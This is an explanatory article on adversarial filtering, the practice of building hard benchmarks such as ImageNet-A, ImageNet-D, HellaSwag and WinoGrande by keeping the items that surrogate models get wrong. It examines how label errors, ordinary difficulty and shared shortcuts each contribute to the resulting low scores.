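# Selecting generated images that fool surrogate models when building hard test sets

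## Background: test sets made from the mistakes of other models

Adversarial filtering is a method of building difficult test sets for machine learning models. The builders gather many images or questions, run one or more existing models on them, discard the items those models get right, and draw the test set from the rest. Researchers first used it for text, in multiple-choice benchmarks such as SWAG. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to photographs to make the test set ImageNet-A. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to generated images.

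Models do very badly on these test sets. ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, scores 67.7% on the standard ImageNet test and 12.6% on ImageNet-D. People who build such sets take drops this large as evidence that models share weaknesses which ordinary tests miss. Critics answer that a test set made from errors will produce low scores whatever the models are like. Both can be partly right, and most of the argument is about how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

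### Image classification and its standard test

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one category from a fixed list. Its standard benchmark is a subset of ImageNet, a database of over 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the subset was assembled for a yearly competition. It has 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers confirmed that each one showed the intended object. Every image has exactly one label.

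Top-1 accuracy is the share of images not used in training for which the model's top prediction matches the recorded label. The competition also used top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the recorded label is among the model's top five predictions. The organisers did not release the test labels, so papers usually report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error in the classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 3.57% in 2015, by then below the roughly 5% error of a trained person. It reached 2.25% in 2017, and the organisers retired the contest.

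Top-1 accuracy has less room to improve than it seems. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the whole validation set, and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Some of the mislabeled images show nothing from the 1,000 categories. On the 48,114 images that do show something from those categories, the classifier EVA-02 matches the original label 91.3% of the time. According to the annotators, the original label names something absent from the picture in 8.6% of these images. A model that named only objects present in the picture could therefore score at most 91.4%, which is 0.1 percentage points above EVA-02's score.

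A benchmark is saturated when differences between good models shrink to the size of the noise in the labels, so that another point of accuracy is no longer informative. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe the same situation in language research, where models had passed the human baseline on standard tests, leaving little room to measure progress. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, so a high score may overstate how well a model handles messier pictures elsewhere.

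One way to build a harder test set is to take new photographs. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, took 5,982 workers to collect. Filtering takes far less human work because a model searches for the hard images.

### The models involved

A supervised classifier learns from images that people have labelled, and outputs one score for each category on its list. ResNet, the 2015 competition winner, is a convolutional network. It passes small filters across the image, layer after layer, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. ResNet-50, the version with 50 layers, is often the model used to filter the images. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and computes, at every layer, how much each patch should draw on each of the others. In a name such as ViT-L/14, L means the network is large and 14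 is the width of a patch in pixels.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet and no fixed list of categories. To classify an image with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per category, typically "A photo of a" followed by the category's name, and picks the category whose sentence CLIP places closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model is given no labelled examples of the task. With this method, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet. CLIP's image encoder can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, so "CLIP ResNet-50" and plain "ResNet-50" have nearly the same architecture but were trained quite differently.

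Vision-language models, such as the early LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, join an image encoder to a large language model and answer questions about pictures in free text. Evaluators have to turn each answer into a category before scoring it, and their choice of method can change the score substantially. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov et al., 2026) compared the usual methods. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 category names and any answer off the list counted as an error. On the same images with the same labels, it scored 62.0% when it could answer freely and software matched its words to the nearest category name.

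Multiple choice is the most lenient method, and Kisel and colleagues conclude that it inflates results. The amount of inflation depends on the wrong options. Replacing random ones with categories that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right answer lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%. ImageNet-D gives these models a question with two options, so guessing would score 50%, compared with 0.1% for a classifier choosing among 1,000 categories. Scores from the two procedures are therefore not directly comparable, even when the images are identical.

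The last kind of model, a diffusion model, generates images. It is trained to remove varying amounts of noise from images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and in a text-to-image model a written prompt guides each step. Given the prompt "A backpack in the wheat field", Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind ImageNet-D, will usually draw one. The builders can then record "backpack" as the label before anybody has looked at the image. This makes labelled images easy to produce, including ones with unusual combinations. But because the label comes from the prompt, it may not match what the model drew.

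### Shortcuts

Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model that learns to answer "cow" whenever it detects green pasture will be right most of the time without having learned much about cows. The pasture is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the object a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the term its standard definition, as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

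The cow example comes from real outputs, which Beery, van Horn and Perona published in 2018 and *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) reproduces. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the recognition system returned "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seashore, "cow" was not among the five leading labels, which were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

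An image's background can carry a lot of information about its label. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites an experiment on PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs, in which a model given only eight background pixels from each image reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance.

An ordinary test set will not expose this kind of shortcut, because its photographs come from the same source as the training photographs and show cows on the same grass. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, just as a network that had learned the shapes would have. When the shapes changed corners,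 its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

Besides saving labour, filtering can remove images that a model gets right by relying on simple cues. If a model relies on pasture to recognise cows, it will get the cows in pastures right, and the filter will delete those images and keep the ones of cows on beaches. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because ImageNet-A leaves out examples that simple cues can solve, a model needs more robust features to score well on it.

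### Filtering a pool

The pool is the full set of candidate images or questions before filtering. A surrogate model is a model whose mistakes determine which items stay; papers on text call it the adversary. Adversarial filtering means removing the items that one or more surrogates answer correctly. Shared failures are the items left when a builder uses several surrogates and keeps only what all of them get wrong. A target model is one that researchers score on the finished set and that played no part in selecting the items. The surrogates stand in for the targets, many of which do not exist yet when builders make the test set.

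The word "adversarial" can be misleading here because in much of machine learning an adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often invisibly, to cause an error. Filtering selects images without altering them.

Selecting images can change a model's score even when the images and the model stay the same. If a model scores 95% on a pool of 1,000 images, it gets 50 wrong, and on a new test set made of only those 50 it scores 0%. A reader who saw only one of these scores would think the model either very good or useless, depending on which score it was.

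The selection rule guarantees the first model's 0%, so that score is not a discovery. The score of a second model, not used in the selection, is more informative. Suppose the second model also gets 95% of the pool right. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would miss about 5% of the 50 images, two or three of them, and score around 95% on the new set. If it made exactly the same mistakes, it would score 0%.

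Suppose the second model scores 40% on the filtered set. It has missed 30 of the 50 images, about twelve times as many as we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Its other 20 errors are among the 950 deleted images, where its accuracy is about 98%. The two models therefore tend to fail on the same images, so the filtered set reflects something beyond the first model's quirks, though we can't tell from the score what that is.

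### Three explanations of a low score

The builders of these test sets attribute the models' shared errors to a shared weakness. On this account, both models learned from photographs in which cows stand on grass, came to depend on the grass, and fail when it is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this conclusion from the low scores of models they had not used for filtering, and Zhang and colleagues likewise see "common failures in vision models" in ImageNet-D. The weakness is usually thought to be a shortcut like this one, though two models could share some other defect, such as relying too much on colour. Under this explanation, unlike others, the image is a fair test, since a person would easily name the object, as would a model that had learned the right features.

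The same 40% could come from ordinary difficulty. Some pictures in any pool are harder than others because the object is tiny or half hidden, or because two categories look nearly alike. Any two competent models will make more of their mistakes on those pictures, so filtering by one model's mistakes also collects pictures that the other finds hard. The second model's score then drops from 95% even if neither model relies on a shortcut, and the drop reflects which pictures the builders discarded at least as much as any flaw in the model.

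Some images are also mislabelled. If a picture of a spoon is labelled "ladle", any model that correctly answers "spoon" is marked wrong, so a filter cannot distinguish a mislabelled image from a hard one. In the small example, a flawless recogniser would score 40% if 30 of the 50 labels were wrong. Thirty wrong labels in a pool of 1,000 is an error rate of 3%, a quarter of what Volkov and colleagues found in ImageNet. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 supervised classifiers over ImageNet's validation set. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that every classifier missed.

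## How ImageNet-D was generated and filtered

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether models still recognise ordinary objects in odd surroundings or made of odd materials. Photographs of such scenes are hard to find online and slow to stage, so they generated images with a diffusion model. They then filtered the images with existing models and asked people to check the ones that remained. In one image that passed both steps, CLIP labelled a plunger on a badminton court "tennis racket".

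The name can cause confusion because Rusak and colleagues (2022) had already published an unrelated dataset called *ImageNet-D*, made up of paintings, sketches and images in other styles.

### Generating the pool

Zhang and colleagues limited ImageNet-D to the 113 categories, such as "plunger", that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a dataset of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. ImageNet-D therefore covers about a ninth of ImageNet's categories and none of its animals.

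For each object, Zhang and colleagues varied one nuisance at a time. A nuisance is an attribute that can change without changing the correct label, such as the background, since a plunger on a badminton court is still a plunger. They took 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, a collection of labelled images that other researchers assembled in 2017 to study what the units inside a network respond to.

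Each kind of nuisance had its own prompt template, giving prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field" for a background, "A knitted backpack" for a texture and "A backpack made of leather" for a material. Each object had 547 prompts, so the 113 objects had 61,811 in total. Zhang and colleagues used every combination, including some that fit the templates badly. For example, the finished set includes an image of a ladle whose listed material is "painted", which the template would turn into "A ladle made of painted".

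Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images from the prompts. Each prompt specifies only an object and one attribute. A prompt for a knitted backpack, for example, leaves the lighting, angle and background to the model. If a classifier fails to recognize the backpack, the cause may be one of these rather than the knitting.

The label comes from the prompt, so every image Stable Diffusion generates from the prompt for a plunger on a badminton court is labeled "plunger", even if it shows a racket.

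CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified about 94 to 96% of the images in the resulting large pool, depending on the nuisance, so Zhang and colleagues needed a way to find the hard ones.

### Filtering by shared failures

Zhang and colleagues reason that an ideal hard test set would contain only images that every tested model gets wrong. Because they could not run future models, they used surrogate models. They define a shared failure as an image that "leads multiple models to predict object's label incorrectly", and they call shared failures transferable "if they also result in low accuracy for unknown target models".

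Both definitions are loose. "Multiple" could mean all of the surrogates or just two, though Zhang and colleagues' usage implies all. "Low" has no threshold or baseline, so a model that did badly on the whole pool would satisfy the definition even if the filter had made no difference. A more useful definition is that failures transfer to a target model when that model scores lower on the filtered images than on the pool they came from.

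ImageNet-D tested eight candidate surrogates to find out whether failures transfer and how many surrogates to use. Five were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14-336px, ViT-B/32, ResNet50 and ResNet101. The other three were supervised classifiers: ResNet50, ViT-L/16 and VGG16, an older convolutional network. One test set contained the background images that a single surrogate failed on, another contained the shared failures of two surrogates, and so on up to eight. The experiment scored three target models on each set: CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

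All three targets became less accurate as the number of surrogates rose. The decline slowed after four surrogates, and the texture and material images showed the same trend. Zhang and colleagues chose four surrogates for the final set: CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, CLIP ResNet50 and the supervised ResNet50. They kept the plunger image because all four models misclassified it.

Adding a surrogate only removes the images that the new surrogate gets right from the test set. If the target's mistakes were unrelated to the new surrogate's, the target would be equally accurate on the removed and remaining images, and its accuracy would not change. The decline in its accuracy therefore means that the models tend to fail on the same images, which could be because they share a weakness or because the images are simply difficult.

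Wrong labels would also produce a decline. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 images, 100 do not show the object in the prompt. Each surrogate gets 95% of the other 9,900 right, the surrogates' mistakes are independent, and none ever gives the recorded label for a bad image. Filtering with one surrogate leaves 495 correctly labelled images and all 100 bad ones, so 17% of the set is mislabelled. Filtering with two leaves about 25 correctly labelled images and the same 100 bad ones, so 80% is mislabelled. Real models make overlapping mistakes, so the mislabelled share would rise more slowly, but each added surrogate would still raise it.

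Zhang and colleagues had people remove bad images from the final set for this reason. They describe this check as a later step and do not say whether they had applied it to the images in the experiment with one to eight surrogates.

The four surrogates could also have been more varied. Three are CLIP models, and two of those have the same architecture and differ mainly in input resolution. The targets are related to the surrogates as well. One is another CLIP model, and Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that LLaVA is built on CLIP's vision encoder. Some of the decline may come from failures that CLIP models share, and targets unrelated to CLIP would have made a stronger test.

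### How many images survived

The final set has 4,835 images, unevenly divided among the three kinds of nuisance.

| Nuisance | Number used | Prompts for 113 objects | Images in ImageNet-D | Images per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | 52,884 | 3,764 | 7.1 |
| Texture | 47 | 5,311 | 498 | 9.4 |
| Material | 32 | 3,616 | 573 | 15.8 |
| Total | 547 | 61,811 | 4,835 | 7.8 |

More than three quarters of the images vary the background, so a model's overall score mostly reflects its performance on those. Material prompts were about twice as productive as background prompts. A few object categories supply many images and many others supply few, so the first group has a large influence on the overall score. Zhang and colleagues take this uneven distribution as a reason to try every combination, since nobody could have guessed which ones would yield hard images.

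Zhang and colleagues do not state how many images they generated per prompt or what share of the pool survived. Nor does the pool seem to be public: the data that Zhang and colleagues uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, have folders for backgrounds, textures, materials and questions, but none for unfiltered images. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-D*, which accompanies a repackaged copy, gives no figure for images per prompt either. (That copy contains 4,838 samples, three more than the original count.)

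Zhang and colleagues separately trained a network on 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those images came from the same pool as ImageNet-D, the pool held at least 116,000 images, and at most 4.2% of them reached the final set.

The material images give a tighter limit. CLIP ViT-L/14 got 6.25% of the material images in the pool wrong. If images survived only when every surrogate failed on them, the 573 material images in the final set must have come from at least 9,168, which is more than two for each of the 3,616 material prompts. If Zhang and colleagues also generated the same number of images for every prompt, they generated at least three per prompt, or at least 185,000 in total. At most 2.6% of the pool, and possibly much less, would then have survived both the filter and the human check.

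### Accuracy on the finished set

Zhang and colleagues scored 25 models on ImageNet-D. These did not include the four surrogates, whose scores the filter would have fixed at zero. The largest drop from ImageNet was 60.1 percentage points, for a supervised ViT-B/16. The supervised ViT-L/16 fell from 68.7% to 9.3%, and CLIP ViT-B/16 from 68.0% to 21.9%. The vision-language models, which had only two options, lost less. LLaVA fell from 79.3% to 49.7%, and MiniGPT-4 from 88.8% to 72.0%.

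Zhang and colleagues describe these as reductions of "up to 60%", but the figures are differences in percentage points. The relative losses are larger. ResNet-101's fall of 55 points, for example, is 81% of its ImageNet accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report a drop of more than 16 points for every model, but one version of LLaVA-NeXT, which appears only in the supplement's longer list, lost 13.9 points.

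The ImageNet-D paper concludes that images chosen because they fool a few models are also reliably hard for models not used in the selection, so diffusion models are a cheap and effective source of hard tests. It predicts that such tests will improve as image generators do, and reports that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to score higher on ImageNet-D.

A 60-point drop in accuracy for a model that had no role in the filtering is strong evidence that its mistakes overlap with the surrogates'. The drop is a much weaker measure of how much odd backgrounds, textures and materials hurt a model, because it compares unfiltered photographs with filtered generated images and so includes any effect of the filter.

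Zhang and colleagues also used ImageNet-D to question ImageNet-C, an older robustness test that adds noise, blur and similar damage to ordinary photographs. They took four training methods that reduce a ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C by altering its training images. None helped on ImageNet-D, where networks trained with these methods scored between 8.8% and 10.1%, compared with 10.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers infer that ImageNet-C does not accurately represent robustness to the changes they are interested in.

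The 10.2% score is hard to explain because a supervised ResNet-50 was one of the surrogates. If the same network had been tested, it would have scored zero under a rule that keeps only images every surrogate fails on. Either Zhang and colleagues tested a separately trained copy or the rule was looser than it appears, and they do not say which. If the rule was looser, the limit of 2.6% no longer holds.

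### Other test sets that keep images because models fail on them

Two years earlier, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal had filtered generated images in a similar way, with one surrogate at a time (*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, 2022). They started from the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, which are already hard for classifiers, and used a captioning model to describe each one in at most two sentences. They generated up to 1,000 images from each description with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and kept the ones the surrogate misclassified, up to a limit per description. Filtering with a ResNet-50 left 12,332 images, and filtering with a ViT-B/16 left 9,536.

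Because Wiles and colleagues used a single surrogate, they could measure how often its failures carried over to another model. They trained a second ResNet-50 identically except for the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images. It failed on 78% of the images chosen with the first, where a failure means the correct label was not among the model's top three. The figure for a second ViT was 77%. So for both architectures, over a fifth of the chosen images depended on the seed used to train the surrogate.

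Models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet failed on 39 to 53% of the ResNet set and 50 to 61% of the ViT set. These rates are far higher than for average generated images. When Wiles and colleagues used plain prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", their ResNet-50 failed on 0.48% of the flies, 0.93% of the crayfish and 0.11% of the Persian cats. It failed on 8%, 18% and 16% of real ImageNet photographs of the same categories. They suspect that Imagen produces more typical, conservative pictures than photographers do, which would explain why a builder has to generate so many images to find hard ones. They needed 9.1 million images to collect 20 Persian cats that the network misclassified as snow leopards.

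More recent sets test vision-language models, and their filtering rules are less strict. *Visual Riddles* (Slobodkin, Maimon and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 generated images, each with a question that depends on a small clue. In one image, a mosquito is near someone scratching their arm. Seven designers made the images with text-to-image models, and at least three other designers reviewed each riddle. The designers' instructions required at least one of the evaluated models, such as Gemini-Pro-1.5, GPT-4 or LLaVA-1.6-34B, to answer the question wrongly. People got 82% of the riddles right, and the best model, Gemini-Pro-1.5, got 40%.

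This rule requires only one model to fail, so it lowers strong models' scores less than a rule requiring every model to fail. LLaVA-1.6-34B answered only 15% of the finished riddles correctly, so its mistakes alone would have admitted the other 85%, however Gemini answered them. However, Slobodkin and colleagues later scored the same models they had named as filters, so selection may have lowered those scores somewhat.

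Visual Riddles also shows the limits of taking an image's label from its prompt. Slobodkin and colleagues gave the prompts for 100 of their images to five openly available diffusion models, and only 61 of the 500 results matched the description. Prompts like ImageNet-D's, with one object and one attribute, are much easier for models to follow.

*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) filtered questions rather than images. It measures how often vision-language models hallucinate, meaning that they describe things the picture does not support. It has 7,748 questions, 4,546 about generated images from online galleries and the rest about photographs. People and language models wrote the questions, other models answered them, and annotators who could see those answers discarded or rewrote any question they judged too easy. Because the filter relies on human judgement, nobody could repeat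 it exactly. One advantage is that photographs and generated images went through the same process. The models' accuracies on the two kinds of image correlated at 0.97, so using generated images made little difference to how the models compared.

Huang and colleagues used model failures at an earlier stage, when writing the prompts. They looked for pairs of photographs that CLIP encodes almost identically but DINOv2, another image encoder, encodes differently. They wrote 800 questions about the photographs, and GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, got 204 wrong. They then had GPT-4V describe what might cause such errors and how to generate similar images, and gave these descriptions to the image generator DALL-E 3.

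Annotators discarded a new image only if they could not write an unambiguous question about it, regardless of whether any model failed on it. GPT-4V's accuracy still fell from 74.5% on the original questions to 38.3% on the 1,200 new ones, and selecting for model failures cannot explain that drop. The comparison is imperfect because the questions changed along with the images, but it suggests that builders can make a test set much harder by changing what they generate.

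Some builders filter generated images only for whether they show the right thing. One example is *CNS-Bench* (2025), which adds effects such as snow or a cartoon style in gradual steps. Its annotators marked images in which the object was no longer recognisable, so that the builders could check their automatic filters against human judgement. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), five experts reduced 18,000 generated pairs of images and captions to 4,698 questions by checking that the pictures matched the text.

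Optimisation methods differ from all of these because they alter an image until a model fails on it. For example, *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) starts from generated images that do not already fool a ResNet-50, and *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) perturbs images separately for each model under test.

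## Filtering rules in ImageNet-A and in text benchmarks

ImageNet-A applied much the same rule to photographs as ImageNet-D did to generated images. Language benchmarks use different rules. Some replace a question's wrong answers, while others remove the questions that a simple classifier can predict most reliably. Because these rules leave different items in the test set, the same low score can mean different things.

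### Photographs that two networks get wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that confusing any two of them would be a glaring mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out rare categories, categories that often appear as a backdrop, such as "valley", and categories that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They then downloaded photographs from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify wildlife pictures, relying on users' labels and tags. ImageNet's test set had too few photographs, and the filter would have left some categories with none.

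Two ResNet-50s did the filtering. Both had learned all of ImageNet, and one had extra training on the 200 categories. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph, and the rule then ran as follows:

1. Delete the photograph if either network classifies any crop correctly.
2. Delete it if either network gives the correct category more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of each confusion, such as the common one between Persian cats and lynxes.
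4. Have people choose the final images from this shortlist.

A photograph passes the first step only if all twenty predictions for it are wrong. The second step removes near misses, such as a picture of a cat that a network rates 40% lynx and 30% Persian cat. The third step keeps a few frequent mix-ups from dominating the set. For the fourth, graduate students memorised the categories and spent several months picking clear pictures that showed only one category.

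For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, of which 8,925 (11%) fooled both networks. The limit on repeated confusions cut these to 1,452. The students then picked 80, about one in every thousand photographs downloaded.

That 11% is surprisingly high. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of ImageNet's photographs right in these 200 categories, so a filter this strict should pass well under 10% of similar pictures. Unless dragonflies are an unusually hard category, the iNaturalist photographs were harder than ImageNet's, or less reliably labelled, before any filtering. The gap between a model's scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-A therefore reflects the change of source as well as the filter.

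The limit on confusions ensured that the errors varied. Because no more than 15 photographs could share a wrong answer, the networks must have given at least 97 different wrong answers for the 1,452 dragonfly photographs. The students then selected about one in 20 of the shortlisted photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues say hundreds more would have qualified if time had allowed. The final 7,500 images therefore reflect people's choices as well as the networks' mistakes.

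### Wrong answers that a classifier cannot spot

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) proposed adversarial filtering to choose the wrong answers in a multiple-choice test. Its 113,000 questions come mostly from video captions. Each gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations, and the right one is normally the real next caption. In one question, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and the right answer is that she sets her fingers on the keys.

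Wrong answers are harder to come by. When people write them, they leave patterns that a model can exploit without understanding the question. On SNLI, an earlier set of sentence pairs that people wrote, a classifier that looks only at short runs of words scores 67.0%, against a baseline of 34.3%. Zellers and colleagues therefore had a language model write 1,023 endings for each question. Machine-written text has telltale patterns of its own, and the filter's job was to find the endings that lacked them:

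1. Give each question nine of its generated endings.
2. Split the questions at random, and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones. This classifier is the discriminator.
3. In the other 20%, find generated endings that the discriminator rates below the real one. Replace two per question with unused endings that it rates higher.
4. Start again with a new random split, until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

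The discriminator combined four simple models. The first used sentence lengths and how predictable a language model found the sentences. The second averaged word embeddings, the third used short runs of words, and the fourth used word order, keeping the 100 most common words and replacing the rest with their parts of speech. Fooling the first model alone was not enough, but after the other three were added, accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People then checked the results and discarded questions whose real ending did not stand out.

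The best model at the time scored 59.2% on the finished questions. A model that saw only the endings scored about 43%, an early sign of trouble because guessing would give 25%. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle traces probably remained, since their discriminator used only stylistic features.

BERT, a language model that Google released soon afterwards, scored 86.7%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, with no description of the scene, and it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT could answer most of the questions without the scene description or the word order, so it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

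To find out whether the problem lay in the discriminator or the generator, Zellers and colleagues reran the filter with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the discriminator. Its accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's old generator, but fell to chance on endings from GPT, OpenAI's first large language model. A filter can only choose among the endings that the generator supplies, so if all 1,023 have a recognisable style, swapping one for another does little to lower the discriminator's accuracy. Likewise, filtering generated images can return only the kinds of picture that the diffusion model produces.

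HellaSwag, the replacement for SWAG, used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them, retraining BERT-Large from its original pretrained state in every round. Zellers and colleagues also added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. After filtering, BERT-Large scored 35% on one-sentence WikiHow endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence endings, because a longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. They settled on two sentences, which people could judge easily but BERT-Large still often got wrong. The WikiHow questions were easier when a weaker model filtered them. BERT-Large scored 63% on questions filtered with BERT-Base, which is a third of its size, and about 41% on questions it had filtered itself.

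Human checking partly reversed the filtering. Some of the endings that fooled BERT-Large were sensible continuations, so workers marked these and Zellers and colleagues replaced them. On the questions from video captions, BERT-Large's score rose from 25.5% before this step to 51.7% on the finished test. Over all of HellaSwag it scored 47.3%, the highest of any model they tried, even though it had been the filter. A fixed network would have scored zero on a test made up only of questions it had already answered wrongly.

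The better generator still left some traces. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed HellaSwag's question text or replaced it with Latin filler, and found that about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same. They report that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model picks the right ending about 62% of the time without the question and 84% with it. They also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 validation questions for faults. It found grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions.

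Those two percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because each question has three wrong endings and only one right one. If every ending had a 24.1% chance of containing an error, about 56% of questions would have an error in at least one wrong ending. The experiment without the questions is better evidence, although a modern model may still recognise some real endings because it saw the WikiHow page in training. Chizhov and colleagues instead attribute the result to flaws in the benchmark itself.

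### Questions that a linear classifier can predict

Test builders can avoid the marks a generator leaves by filtering existing questions instead of generating new ones. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which removes whole questions from an existing pool. Paid workers wrote the sentences in that pool, and a reader has to work out what a word in each one refers to. In a classic example of the type, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the reader has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

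AFLite does not read the sentences directly. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents its input. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 of their questions and set those questions aside. They then had RoBERTa compute an embedding for each of the remaining 47,000. It did this only once, which makes AFLite much cheaper than retraining BERT-Large in every round. The filter then repeats these steps:

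1. Pick 10,000 questions at random, train a linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
2. Compute each question's predictability score.
3. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided those scores are at least 0.75.
4. Go back to the first step with the questions that remain, and stop once fewer than 500 reach 0.75.

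The predictability score of a question is a simple fraction:

score = correct predictions of its answer ÷ all predictions of its answer

Only classifiers that did not train on a question count toward its score. In the first round, that leaves about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 45 of them answer correctly, the score is 0.9 and the question will probably be removed. A question with a score of 0.7 stays, even though most of the classifiers get it right. ImageNet-A's rule would remove a photograph even if only one answer in twenty were correct.

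AFLite kept 12,282 of WinoGrande's questions, about a quarter, after roughly 70 rounds. Scores become less reliable towards the end because each classifier trains on 10,000 questions, which by then are most of those left, and scores only the rest. As a result, only about 12 of the 64 classifiers can score any one question.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical justification for this loop. It defines a dataset's "representation bias" as the expected accuracy of a given kind of classifier trained on the embeddings of a random part of the data and tested on the rest. An ideal filter would find the subset, above some minimum size, with the lowest representation bias, but there are too many subsets to try them all. Because the expected accuracy is the average of the individual predictability scores, removing the items with the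 highest scores is a reasonable approximation. The scores change as items are removed, so AFLite recalculates them after each removal.

Filtering repeatedly makes the remaining items harder. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a version that used one model and removed the most predictable items in a single pass. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 72.1% after the single pass and 62.6% after AFLite, with the same number of items left. They count the lower score as a success for AFLite. It means that AFLite removed more of the patterns RoBERTa could use, but not that all of those patterns were shortcuts.

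In one pair of sentences that AFLite removes from WinoGrande, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores some blocks, because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer by matching the positive word with the thing the monkey likes. No single word reveals the answer, so a filter based on word counts misses the pattern. Sakaguchi and colleagues call it a dataset-specific bias, but creatures do find the things they love exciting, so relying on that association is not obviously a flaw.

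They also compared the distribution of embeddings for questions whose answer is the first option with that for questions whose answer is the second, along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. The KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 after AFLite. It was 2.51 after removing questions at random and 2.42 after a filter based on word counts. The drop under AFLite is large, but it was almost bound to happen because AFLite deletes questions whose answers a linear classifier can predict from these same embeddings.

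### Evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted a shortcut. The data were points in two rings, one inside the other, and the task was to tell which ring a point belonged to. A linear classifier cannot learn this because no straight line separates the rings, but a support vector machine can because it can draw a curved boundary. The researchers then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the ring, and gave the rest random noise, so that a linear classifier could do well too.

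They made four versions, with the rings at different distances from each other. The linear classifier scored 74–84% before filtering and 51–53% after AFLite, which is close to guessing. The support vector machine's score fell much less, from 84–97% to 71–91%, with the largest drop where the rings were closest together. AFLite had removed many of the points that could be classified using the shortcut, but a suitable model could still do the remaining task.

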